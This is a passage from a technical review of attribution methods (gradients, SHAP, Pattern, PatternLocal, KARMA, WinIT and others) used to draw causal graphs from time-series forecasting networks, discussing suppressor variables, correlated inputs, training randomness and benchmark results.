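The first step is plausible because, in the linear pair above, gradient descent learned the shared direction about 200 times as fast as the difference. The same calculation suggests a limit to the benefit. Fast learning along the shared direction may exclude an effect of the target, but it does not show which of the correlated causes is the parent, and it might also exclude a real cause outside the shared direction.

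The result applies less directly to a forecaster that receives only past values, because the effects of the value it predicts have not happened yet. The false arrows in this section come mostly from other past inputs that resemble a parent. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that correlation always makes a network's selection of inputs worse.

### Suppressor variables

Let z and η be independent with mean zero and variance 1, and let

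x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

y = z.

The best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which recovers y exactly. Its sensitivities are 1 and −1, so x₂ scores as highly as x₁ even though x₂ is independent of y. An input like x₂, which improves a prediction by removing noise from another input, is called a suppressor variable. For example, x₁ could be a pressure gauge that also responds to temperature, and x₂ a thermometer. If a later flow depends only on the true pressure, the attribution graph would still contain an arrow from temperature to flow.

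In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues used examples like this to show that brain imaging researchers could not read the weights of a linear model as a map of relevant signals, because a large weight might belong to a channel that recorded only noise. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while baseline blood pressure depends on age. A good model would use age to correct the blood pressure reading, and an attribution method would then assign importance to age.

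Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the scores for a more general case. Here z is +1 or −1, the noise in x₁ and x₂ has standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and the two noise terms have correlation c. The optimal weights satisfy

w₂ / w₁ = −c·s₁ / s₂.

With c = 0.8 and s₁ three times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative input. Standardizing the inputs changes the size of the ratio to c·s₁/√(1 + s₁²), which is always below 1. The suppressor would then rank second of the two inputs, but strong noise could bring its weight close to that of the informative input.

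Gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME (which fits a linear model around one input) and permutation tests all give the suppressor a nonzero score whenever c is not zero. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues give a formula for integrated gradients that contains squared inputs, which cannot be right for a linear model. The correct score is the weight times the difference between the input and the baseline, which is also generally nonzero.

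Four of the approaches they examine, including Pattern and FIRM, do give the suppressor a score of zero. Pattern, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014, replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the example, the output is z, whose covariance with x₂ is zero. FIRM measures how much the average output changes with one input's value when correlated inputs are allowed to change along with it.

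In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested this on simulated 64-pixel images. A class signal occupied two patches on the left. A distractor unrelated to the class overlapped one of them and also filled a patch on the upper right. All the pixels also had correlated noise. The benchmark contained 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. Linear classifiers reached nearly perfect accuracy at the highest strength.

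AUROC measured how well each method ranked pixels with a class signal above the rest. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and relevance propagation did moderately well, while Pattern and FIRM approached a perfect score. Some methods, including relevance propagation, gave the distractor-only patch more importance than the signal-only patch.

The benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is statistically associated with the class. Pattern measures association with the output of an accurate classifier, so it is almost guaranteed to succeed. The result is good evidence that the other methods do not measure this kind of association, but it does not show that association is the right criterion for a causal graph.

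### Conditional dependence and causes

Haufe and colleagues' criterion, the statistical association property, requires that any input to which a method gives significant importance be statistically dependent on the target. They consider this property necessary, but not sufficient, for using attribution scores to check models, make scientific discoveries or choose interventions.

A defender of gradient scores can reply that x₂ is informative about y once x₁ is known. If x₁ = 1, learning that x₂ = 1 reveals that z = 0. Granger causality and the score energy in Wang and colleagues' theorem both measure this conditional dependence. The network's forecasts also use x₂, so an attribution method that ignored it would misdescribe the network.

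The reply is correct, but it does not make x₂ a cause. Both z and η affect x₁, and conditioning on a common effect makes its independent causes dependent. In the gauge example, given a high reading, a low temperature makes a high true pressure more likely. Warming the instrument would change both the thermometer and gauge readings but not the flow. Altering only the thermometer reading would change the forecast, but the flow would stay the same.

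In this example, the true pressure z causes y, but it was recorded only with error. Because z also affects x₁, it is a hidden common cause. Neither x₁ nor x₂ causes y, since changing the gauge reading would not change the flow either. If z were among the inputs, the best predictor would use it alone and both false arrows would disappear.

The association criterion also fails as a test for causes. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let y = x₁·x₂. Both inputs are parents of y, but y is independent of each one alone. A method with the statistical association property would therefore have to give both inputs a score of zero.

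In the three-variable chain, scoring inputs by association instead selects too many of them. The Pattern scores of the best predictor of X3 are the covariances between that predictor and the inputs. Dividing each score by its input's standard deviation gives the same ranking as the correlations with X3. All six inputs have nonzero scores, including X1(t−1), which is too recent to have affected X3. Replacing gradients with Pattern would therefore remove suppressors but bring back the indirect and coincidental links that gradients were meant to exclude.

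### Redrawing an input from its conditional distribution

FIT (Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2020) and its later extension WinIT (Kin Kwan Leung and colleagues) replace an input with values drawn from a generative model conditioned on other inputs, which is meant to keep the altered inputs realistic. They then measure how the predictive distribution changes. WinIT adds up these changes over a window of later predictions, so it can detect delayed effects.

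*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* applies both methods to its three models. They give X1 a score of 0.00 under all three, which is correct for f₁ and f₃ but wrong for f₂, which does depend on X1. Dynamask, which learns a mask over the inputs and blurs the masked values, gives X1 a score of 0.01 under f₂, which the paper counts as a detection.

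Conditional sampling would detect the missed arrow if it used the exact distribution. The gradient results in the table fit γ = δ = 0.5 and a standard normal X1. With those values, redrawing x₁ from its exact distribution given x₂ would change the forecast of f₂ by 0.50 on average and leave the forecasts of f₁ and f₃ unchanged, so an ideal version of the method would pass all three tests. The zero scores from FIT and WinIT probably come from the learned generators or from the way the two methods compute their scores.

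Even an ideal version could not resolve exact dependence between inputs. Given X1, a new draw of X2 always equals the old value, so X2 scores zero as well. Near-dependence lowers scores too, but not to zero. For a parent with a coefficient of 0.5, the average change falls from 0.56 when inputs are uncorrelated to 0.08 when the parent has a correlation of 0.99 with another input. A threshold chosen for uncorrelated inputs would remove the parent.

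Redrawing the two inputs together would restore the average change to 0.56. This supports an arrow from the pair but doesn't show which of the two inputs is responsible. Choosing which inputs to group is harder for autocorrelated series, where each lag resembles the next and there may be no natural boundary between groups.

Conditional sampling does not remove suppressors, because it measures conditional dependence, which suppressors have. In the example with the gauge and the thermometer, resampling x₂ given x₁ changes the forecast by 0.80 on average, because x₂ still varies when x₁ is fixed.

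### The KARMA surrogate

*Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (Tunyi, 2026) replaces the network with a table of probabilities. The method, KARMA, sorts each variable's values into bins, usually two to five. It then looks for the shortest recent history long enough to reproduce the network's forecasts, by replacing everything older with a fixed baseline and measuring how much the forecasts change on average. For each binned history of that length, the table gives the probability that the forecast falls in each bin.

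To score an arrow, KARMA changes the bin of one variable at one lag, averages the resulting forecast probabilities over all possible bins, and measures how far this average lies from the original probabilities. It averages these distances over the histories and keeps the arrow if the result exceeds a threshold. Tunyi reports these results on simulated linear processes:

| Series | Lags | True arrows | Precision | Recall | F1 |
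|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

These tests apply KARMA to the exact equations of the process, not to a trained network, so correlated inputs cause no estimation error. Tunyi leaves integrated gradients out of the comparison because they would return the exact coefficient sizes. Plain gradients would also return them, and would find every arrow in all five systems without a false one. The experiment shows that KARMA can rank inputs better than TimeSHAP and WinIT, but gives no reason to prefer it to a gradient.

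Binning can also produce a false arrow from an input that the forecast does not depend on. Suppose a forecast depends only on x₂, which has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. With two bins per variable, the average of x₂ within its upper bin is 0.89 when x₁ is also in its upper bin, and 0.28 when x₁ is in its lower bin. Knowing the bin of x₁ therefore changes the forecast probabilities even after fixing the bin of x₂. More bins would reduce this effect but multiply the number of histories.

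Tunyi's example on air pollution in Beijing has 11 variables, three bins and four lags, which gives 3⁴⁴ possible histories, or about 10²¹. KARMA restricts its estimates to histories that occur in the data, or pools similar ones. But Tunyi's proof about the threshold assumes that changing one bin in a history always gives another history that occurs. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, one is almost never in the lowest of three bins while the other is in the highest. Even when the assumption holds, the proof guarantees only that the chance of keeping an absent arrow is below one half.

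Tunyi also describes lags beyond the selected history as having a certified score of zero. The certificate is an average over windows, with a tolerance of 0.049 in the Beijing example. An older input that changed the forecast by 2 in 1% of windows could add only 0.02 to the average, which is within that tolerance. KARMA is perhaps most useful for finding how much recent history a forecaster normally needs, and its tests on real data address that use more directly. On a dataset of electricity transformer temperatures, it scored 0.71 at identifying the time steps that mattered to a convolutional network, while the next-best method scored 0.49.

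### PatternLocal

Pattern uses a single set of weights, so it cannot describe a network whose sensitivities change from sample to sample. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend it with a method called PatternLocal. It first fits a linear approximation with weights w around one input, using LIME, SHAP or a gradient. It then scores input j by

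aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ), where ỹ = w·x.

The covariance and variance come from training samples near the input, with closer samples counting more.

In the paper's example, the inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the target is the sign of s₁·s₂. The network has to use x₃ to remove d from the other two inputs. Because d enters the three inputs with coefficients 1, −1 and 1, the gradient always satisfies w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. The covariance between x₃ and ỹ is the variance of d times this sum, so x₃, the suppressor, scores zero.

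This calculation uses the covariances of the full dataset, although the formula calls for those of nearby samples. Within a small enough neighbourhood, almost any smooth distribution looks flat, and the correlation that exposes the suppressor disappears. In the simpler case with x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, suppose the samples are normally distributed and their influence declines with distance as a normal curve of width h. The ratio of the suppressor's score to that of x₁ is then

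1 / (1 + h²).

The ratio falls as h grows, from 0.8 at h = 0.5 to 0.5 at h = 1 and 0.1 at h = 3. A wide neighbourhood removes the suppressor, but a narrow one follows the network's local behaviour more closely and leaves the suppressor in place.

Gjølbye and colleagues found that PatternLocal produced fewer false attributions than other explanation methods in two nonlinear tasks on simulated images, but simple edge-detection filters did as well or better with moving shapes and correlated noise. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings against known answers, which would not be available for a real causal graph. They also note that PatternLocal needs enough representative data near each input and assumes that samples are aligned.

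For time series, a wide neighbourhood also reintroduces the weakness of Pattern, because any input correlated with ỹ gets a score even if the network doesn't use it. One could compare the gradient and association scores instead of choosing between them. An input with a clear gradient and no association with the target may be a suppressor, although a parent that acts only through an interaction shows the same combination.

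If the source of the noise is known, it is better to remove the noise before training. An engineer who knows how temperature affects the pressure gauge can correct its readings and train the network on the corrected series. The thermometer reading is then no longer useful for cancelling noise, and the network's sensitivity to it drops to zero unless temperature affects the flow in some other way.

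## Scores that describe the network rather than the process

When inputs are highly correlated, a network can rely on any of them. The attribution map also depends on the network's architecture, training and random initialization, even when data are plentiful. Researchers disagree about what the scores should describe, and therefore about whether this dependence is an error.

### True to the model or true to the data

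The dispute arose over the two versions of SHAP described earlier, the marginal version, which ignores the dependence between inputs, and the conditional version, which accounts for it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares them on a program that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, where both inputs are 0 or 1 and always equal. When both are 1, the output exceeds its average by 0.5. The marginal version assigns all of this to x₁. The conditional version assigns 0.25 to each input, because x₁ can be inferred from x₂.

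Janzing and colleagues prefer the marginal version because it measures the effect of setting one input while the others keep their usual distribution. They distinguish a feature of an object in the world from the number fed into the program, and their interventions change only the number. Their causal claims therefore concern only the program's output, which makes them claims about the model graph.

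Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They call marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data", and they give an example in favor of each. The first example uses a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. Setting an applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values lowered the predicted risk much more when the ranking came from marginal scores. For the second, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. When they fitted a linear model with an L1 penalty to these data, conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did.

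Chen and colleagues point out that coefficients are partial derivatives and so belong with the marginal scores. The gene result therefore seems to count against reading causes from sensitivities, but the penalty explains much of it. An absolute penalty tends to keep one gene from a correlated group, not always the right one, and conditional scores assign some credit to the others. Adding a squared penalty, which spreads the coefficients over the group, also helped the marginal scores recover more of the genes. Fitting that model took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

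Spreading credit across correlated inputs is useful only when the model relies on the wrong ones. The best predictor of X3(t) in the three-variable chain is 0.5·X2(t−1), which needs no correction. With X1(t−2) and X2(t−1) as the inputs, the conditional scores are 0.2·X1(t−2) and 0.5·X2(t−1) − 0.2·X1(t−2). Their mean absolute values are 0.37 and 0.54, so an indirect cause that the predictor does not use gets about two-thirds of the true parent's score. Scores that are true to the data in this sense reflect its correlations rather than the process graph.

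In recent work, Sarpong and Commey contrast Janzing and colleagues with Kjersti Aas and colleagues, who prefer conditional scores for risk management because marginal scores evaluate the model on input combinations that never occur. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) also lists causal Shapley values, which pass interventions through an assumed causal graph. The user has to supply this graph, so these values can't help find it.

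### Shifting the network's inputs

Wang and colleagues call interventions "a gold standard for causal relationships" when they introduce their input-shift check, in which relevance agreed closely with the change in the predictions. But they intervene on the network's inputs and measure its outputs, so the check tests relationships in the network rather than in the process that produced the data.

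In the earlier example, a hidden common cause drives both A and B, and the best forecast of B(t) is 0.5·A(t−1). Shifting A(t−1) by one standard deviation, about 1.41, moves the forecast by 0.71, but the same shift in the real process leaves B unchanged. Relevance and the input shift would agree perfectly, and both would wrongly support an arrow from A to B.

Linearity explains the closer agreement on linear data more simply than Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the network learned the causal structure more accurately. In a linear function with coefficient w on a standardized, normally distributed input, a shift of one standard deviation changes the output by |w|, and the mean absolute relevance is about 0.8·|w|. The two measures are then exactly proportional, whether or not the coefficients match the process. A network trained on linear data is usually close to linear, so it would show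 this agreement even if it had learned the wrong parents.

Mysore is more careful about a similar test, stating that the effect of deleting an internal connection is evidence about the model's computation, not about the process that generated the data. Tunyi says much the same about changing past inputs in KARMA. These tests are still useful for finding faults in the scores, such as relevance propagation missing the gate variable in the earlier LSTM example.

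Architecture affects gradients only through the function the network computes. If two networks compute the same smooth function throughout a region, their gradients there are identical. Where the data fill the region, a difference between two gradient maps therefore means that the networks learned different functions. Off the support of the data, gradients can differ even between networks that give the same forecasts on all the data. Relevance scores can differ even between networks that compute the same function everywhere.

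### The pull toward recent lags

Wang and colleagues found that medium-strength scores, between 0.1 and 0.3, made up a larger share at lag 1 than at longer lags, and inferred that their transformer gives more weight to recent time steps. They attribute this to causal masking, which prevents each position from using later ones, and to self-attention's tendency to concentrate on recent positions, but they did not test this explanation.

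Their training objective may contribute, because the network learns to predict from every shorter history as well as from the full window. With a window of L steps, lag 1 is available in all L predictions and lag L in only one. When the history is too short to include the true parent, the best substitute is often a more recent value of the same series.

A small calculation shows how large the effect could be. Take a standardized series s in which neighboring values have a correlation of 0.95, each value depending on the past only through the one before, and a target equal to 0.5·s(t−3) plus noise. Suppose a linear forecaster has to use the same coefficients for histories of one, two and three steps. With unlimited data, it learns these coefficients:

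| Training | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full window only | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Histories of one, two and three steps | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

A transformer can adapt to the length of the history, so it does not have to do this badly. With enough capacity and training, the bias from this source should disappear. Training only on full windows would test the explanation. Wang and colleagues trained their convolutional network this way but did not compare its scores with the transformer's at each lag.

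### Fading gradients in recurrent networks

In an LSTM, the forget gate multiplies the memory at every step, so the sensitivity to an old input, along the path through the memory, contains the product of all the forget gates since then. If every gate is at 0.9, the product is 0.12 after 20 steps and 0.005 after 50. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) derives a similar decay, but its formula also multiplies by the output gate at each step. This exaggerates the fading, because the memory does not pass through the output gate between steps. An LSTM can also learn to keep a forget gate close to 1, and at 0.99 the product after 50 steps is still 0.61.

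To measure the fading, Ismail and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two classes of series, each with 100 features and 100 time steps. The data were noise except for a block of features that was shifted up in one class and down in the other. Their remedy, input-cell attention, gives the LSTM a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far at each step, so that gradients have a short path back to early inputs. The overlap score in this table compares the gradient map with the absolute input values and would be 1 for a perfect match:

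| Informative steps | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Accuracy with input-cell attention | Overlap with input-cell attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Middle 40 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Last 30 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

In the first row, the LSTM did little better than guessing, so a map that left out the early block described the network correctly. The second row is more troubling because the overlap was zero even though the network must have used the middle block, the only informative part of the data. But the overlap score depends on the size of the gradients as well as their location, so a map with very small gradients would score near zero even if it ranked every input correctly.

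A second experiment gives better evidence that the map was wrong about the network. Ismail and colleagues trained an LSTM to identify which task a person was performing in a brain scanner, using recordings of the task followed by a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70% of the top tenth of inputs in the LSTM's map came from that period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the inputs ranked highest in the map of the network with input-cell attention lowered it by 6%, so the LSTM depended more on those inputs than on the ones ranked highest in its own map.

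These networks gave one answer after the last step. A forecaster predicts the next value, which often does depend most on recent inputs, so some decline with lag is expected. Fading is a problem for a causal graph when a parent acts after a long delay. Even if the network has partly learned the link, the link's score may fall below a threshold that noise at lag 1 can pass. Input-cell attention may help recover such a parent, but it requires training a different network, whose map does not explain the original one.

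### The right time step and the wrong series

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, extended the comparison to 70 simulated datasets and several architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers. They reported results only for classifiers with accuracy above 95%. Architecture affected precision and recall more than any other factor, and no attribution method clearly stood out.

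Most methods found the informative time steps but could not tell which features mattered within them. If one feature at a given step scored highly, nearly all the others at that step did too. This error can add many false parents to a causal graph. Suppose only one of ten series is a parent of the target, and it acts at lag 2. A map with this fault would give all ten series high scores at lag 2, so the summary graph would show ten parents instead of one.

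The cause of the confusion is unknown, but Ismail and colleagues found that it depended on how the network received the data. Maps were accurate for a convolutional network that treated the series as an image, whereas those for a temporal convolutional network marked whole time steps. They also warn that low recall does not always mean the map is wrong, because a classifier with many informative inputs can ignore some of them.

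One remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time steps and features separately. It first masks all the features at each time step in turn and measures how much the whole attribution map changes. For the steps that change the map most, it then masks one feature at a time. The final score is the product of the two changes. For plain gradients in a temporal convolutional network, rescaling raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. These gains are modest given the extra computation. With 50 steps and 50 features, the first stage needs 50 additional maps, and the second needs 50 more for each step it examines.

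All of this evidence concerns classification. *WinTSR* (2024) criticizes earlier studies for testing only classification and relying on simple recurrent networks, and it also tests a windowed version of the rescaling on regression and newer architectures. Tunyi's experiments on forecasters show that architecture matters too. Tunyi removed the time steps that each method ranked highest and scored the resulting change in the forecasts. On air pollution in Beijing, WinIT scored 0.29 for one recurrent network (a GRU), 0.10 for another (an LSTM) and 0.28 for a convolutional network. Integrated gradients varied less, from 0.22 to 0.29, and scored well above WinIT on the LSTM but below it on the convolutional network.

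### Attention weights in shallow and deep transformers

Attention weights show how much each position draws from every other, so they resemble a ready-made attribution map. Wang and colleagues found that graphs drawn from attention were fairly accurate in one-layer transformers and agreed well with graphs drawn from relevance. In their deep, four-layer transformers, attention revealed little about the causal structure.

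In a network with several layers, attention weights can misrepresent which inputs affect the output because earlier layers mix the positions. Suppose that two positions hold x₁ and x₂, and that the first layer replaces each with the average of the two. If the second layer then puts all its weight on the first position, the output is 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂, even though the second position has a weight of zero. In a one-layer network, the weights correspond to the original inputs, but they can still mislead because each weight multiplies a learned transformation of its input. An input with a weight of 0.9 contributes nothing if that transformation maps it to zero.

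Choosing a shallow network to keep attention readable may make the recovered graph less accurate. In Wang and colleagues' nonlinear and long-range settings, deeper transformers with relevance scores recovered the structure more accurately. *Attention for Causal Relationship Discovery from Biological Neural Dynamics* (Lu, Tabassum and colleagues, 2023) reports a more favorable result for attention. In transformers trained to forecast the activity of simulated neurons, cross-attention recovered the known connections at least as accurately as a popular causal discovery method. This supports using attention in that design, but it does not show that attention would work in a deeper stack.

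### Equally accurate training runs

Two runs with the same data and settings can also give different maps. In the earlier example, the two inputs have a correlation of 0.99 and the target is 0.5·x₁ plus noise of variance 1. Early stopping leaves the difference between the two coefficients almost at its initial value, which can vary from run to run.

If both coefficients start at random values with a standard deviation of 0.3, then with unlimited data the final coefficient of x₁ averages about 0.26, with a standard deviation of about 0.21 between runs. The non-parent x₂ has the larger coefficient in about 49% of runs. The error variance averages about 1.002, so forecasting accuracy would barely distinguish the good runs from the bad ones. Averaging the maps of many runs would remove the randomness but still wrongly give both inputs nearly equal scores.

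Published figures rarely isolate the effect of chance in training. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.64 ± 0.12 on one type of nonlinear data. PCMCI, the forerunner of PCMCI+, trains no network, yet its F1 on the same type of data also varied, by ± 0.06. The ± 0.12 therefore includes differences between the simulated datasets as well as between training runs. Measuring the effect of chance in training alone would require retraining many times on a fixed dataset.

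Differences in architecture can be just as hard to detect from forecasts. Mysore compared six designs in the same pipeline, including linear, attention-based and spline-based ones. On weather data, their mean squared errors all lay between 0.149 and 0.152, so low error would give little reason to trust one design's map over another's.

### Three general results and their reach

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, or by retraining it on shuffled labels. A map that hardly changes cannot be describing what the network learned. In image classifiers, plain gradient maps changed, while maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass, barely did. Mysore cites this work as a warning that maps can look reasonable even when the parameters are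 random.

The weight test applies directly to a forecaster's averaged scores, by comparing the trained network's score matrix with that of an untrained network. Averaging removes the outline of any single input, so some of the ways image maps mislead will matter less, but it does not remove a preference for certain lags. An untrained LSTM usually has forget gates near 0.5, so its sensitivity along the memory path roughly halves with every step back. If a trained network shows the same profile, the profile may come from the architecture rather than from training. The test can also expose relevance rules that are insensitive to later layers. Passing it shows only that the scores depend on the weights, so a map with many false arrows could easily pass.

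Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret identified a problem specific to classifiers. A classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same function of the inputs to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can change the logits' gradients in any way at all. For example, a network might predict whether the next value will rise or fall with the logits

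rise: x₁ + 5·x₂

fall: 5·x₂.

The probability of a rise depends only on x₁, yet the logit for a rise is five times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁. Averaging over samples doesn't help, because the gradient with respect to x₂ is 5 in every sample.

Forecasters that are trained on squared error or that predict a mean and a variance avoid this problem, because anything added to their outputs changes the forecast. The problem remains for forecasters that divide the range of the next value into bins and predict a probability for each. Wang and colleagues suggest differentiating the logits in such cases, but the score in their theorem is the derivative of the log-probability, which is correctly zero for x₂ here.

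The third result is a theorem from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024). It covers methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, whose scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and whose scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each model. If the class of possible models is rich enough, these scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model responds to changes in an input.

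The theorem is not limited to classifiers. Consider a forecaster with the output

f(x) = 0.5·x + 0.05·sin(20·x)

and a baseline of zero. At x = 1.0 and x = 1.1, integrated gradients give nearly equal scores of 0.546 and 0.550. But the slope of f is 0.91 at the first point and −0.50 at the second, so the same small increase in x would raise one forecast and lower the other. The score correctly gives the total change from the baseline, which says little about the response nearby.

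Averaging scores over samples shows whether the forecast depends on the input at all, rather than how it responds at one point. In the ideal setting described earlier for gradient scores, the mean absolute integrated gradient is zero exactly when the input has no influence. This is consistent with the theorem, which therefore does not rule out drawing a model graph from averaged scores. The theorem does apply to reading the sign or strength of a response off an individual score. It does not cover plain gradients, because they do not add up to the prediction. It also does not directly cover relevance propagation, because those scores depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself.

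### Checks to run on a map

Retraining with new seeds is the simplest check. The data and settings stay fixed while the starting weights and the order of the training batches change, and one counts how many of the resulting graphs contain each arrow. Two or three runs are too few, since even five runs will all agree about 6% of the time if chance alone decides which of two inputs ranks first.

An untrained network of the same design provides a baseline for the lag profile. Several sets of random weights are better than one, because a single set produces arbitrary differences between series. A second architecture used for comparison should differ from the first in the feature that may be distorting the scores. For a suspected recency bias, a convolutional network trained on full windows is a better comparison than another transformer trained on histories of every length.

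Comparing the map with the effect of removing inputs requires choosing the replacement values carefully. Setting a series to zero can create histories that never occur. Tunyi instead replaced whole time steps with values predicted by a linear model of the series. Ismail and colleagues used new samples from the true distribution, which they knew because they had simulated the data. They also found that a steep fall in accuracy is weak evidence that a map is correct, since the methods that caused the steepest falls often had the lowest precision and recall.

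Each check can expose some faults and not others:

| Fault in the map | New seeds | Untrained network | Second architecture | Input removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance decides between correlated inputs | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |
| The architecture favors recent lags | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The scores miss an input that the network uses | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| A hidden common cause creates a false arrow | No | No | No | No |

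Input removal does not reveal the error in the second row if the network really relies too much on recent lags, because the map then describes the network correctly. In the last row, every accurate forecaster of B has to use A, so the false arrow from A to B would still appear after retraining with new seeds and a new architecture, and removing A would make the forecasts worse.

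## How well the graphs match known ones

When researchers know the process graph, they can measure how much these faults reduce accuracy. Most known graphs come from simulations, where published results range from nearly perfect on linear data to an AUPRC of about 0.1 on gene networks. Some of this spread comes from how researchers turned each method's output into a graph, so the scores below should be compared with the score of a trivial graph.

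### Simulations with up to 100 variables

Wang and colleagues ran a large set of tests with a simulator that gives each variable about three parents, at lags of up to five steps in the basic setting. The recordings had 50,000, 100,000 or a million steps. For the transformer, they kept the three highest-scoring inputs per target. The competitors included PCMCI with a linear independence test, a multivariate Granger test and two linear methods. DYNOTEARS fits a linear model with a sparsity penalty, and VAR-LiNGAM makes use of noise that is not normal. The table gives F1 for different numbers of variables:

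| Method | Linear, 10 | Linear, 25 | Linear, 50 | Linear, 100 | Nonlinear, 25 | Nonlinear, 50 | Nonlinear, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| PCMCI | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Multivariate Granger | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

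The published nonlinear results include a column for 10 variables, but it repeats the linear scores. The apparent drop from 0.95 to 0.60 between 10 and 25 variables therefore comes from the switch from a linear to a nonlinear process. The transformer's score hardly changes between 25 and 100 variables in the nonlinear results.

On linear data, the transformer scores about as high as it can when it selects three parents for every target. Some variables have fewer than three parents, so even a perfect ranking would score only 0.95, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.97 under this rule.

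PCMCI's decline mostly reflects the significance level rather than a failure to cope with many variables. With five lags, 100 variables have 50,000 candidate arrows. A test that wrongly accepts 5% of absent arrows would produce about 24, 153, 619 and 2,486 false arrows at the four linear sizes. PCMCI made 25, 161, 625 and 2,500 errors and missed none of the true arrows. Using a stricter level, or keeping only the three strongest links per target, would probably have brought its results close to the transformer's.

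The Granger test's precision was 0.20 with 5 lags, 0.10 with 10, 0.04 with 25 and 0.02 with 50, which is one divided by the number of lags each time. This would happen if the test picked the right pairs of series and the scoring then counted an arrow at every lag. A summary graph, which leaves out lags, would have given a fairer comparison.

### Nonlinear processes

The type of nonlinearity matters more than the number of variables. These are the results for three kinds of process with 10 variables:

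| Process | Transformer F1 | Transformer recall | PCMCI F1 | PCMCI recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of sigmoids | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Neural network plus noise | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Neural network with noise as an input | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

PCMCI does clearly better on the last process, and on the other two the differences are smaller than the transformer's own variation between datasets. PCMCI's linear test also found more of the true arrows in both neural-network processes, although the 5% significance level again let through more than 20 false ones. If a stricter level had removed all the false arrows and kept all the true ones, its F1 would have been 0.60, 0.88 and 0.89. These figures are upper limits, because a stricter level might also have removed true arrows that only just passed.

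The transformer did better, at 0.73 against 0.40, on a mixture of piecewise-linear and monotonic functions. Judging by the error counts, this result appears to pool systems of different sizes, which would lower PCMCI's score for the reason just given. All these figures appear to be averages over the three recording lengths. The transformer improved steadily with more data, so its scores at a million steps should be higher than these averages. Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller models with stronger built-in assumptions, such as their convolutional network, can need less data.

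The transformer stayed accurate with long delays on linear data. Its F1 was 0.96, 0.95 and 0.98 with windows of 10, 25 and 50 steps. The nonlinear version of this test is hard to interpret, because PCMCI, DYNOTEARS and two Granger tests have exactly the same published scores as in the linear version. VAR-LiNGAM also scores 0.99 on the nonlinear data with 10 lags, which would be surprising if the data were strongly nonlinear. With 25 lags it falls to 0.00 even on linear data, where it scored 0.96 with 10 lags, and this looks more like a numerical failure than a limit of the method.

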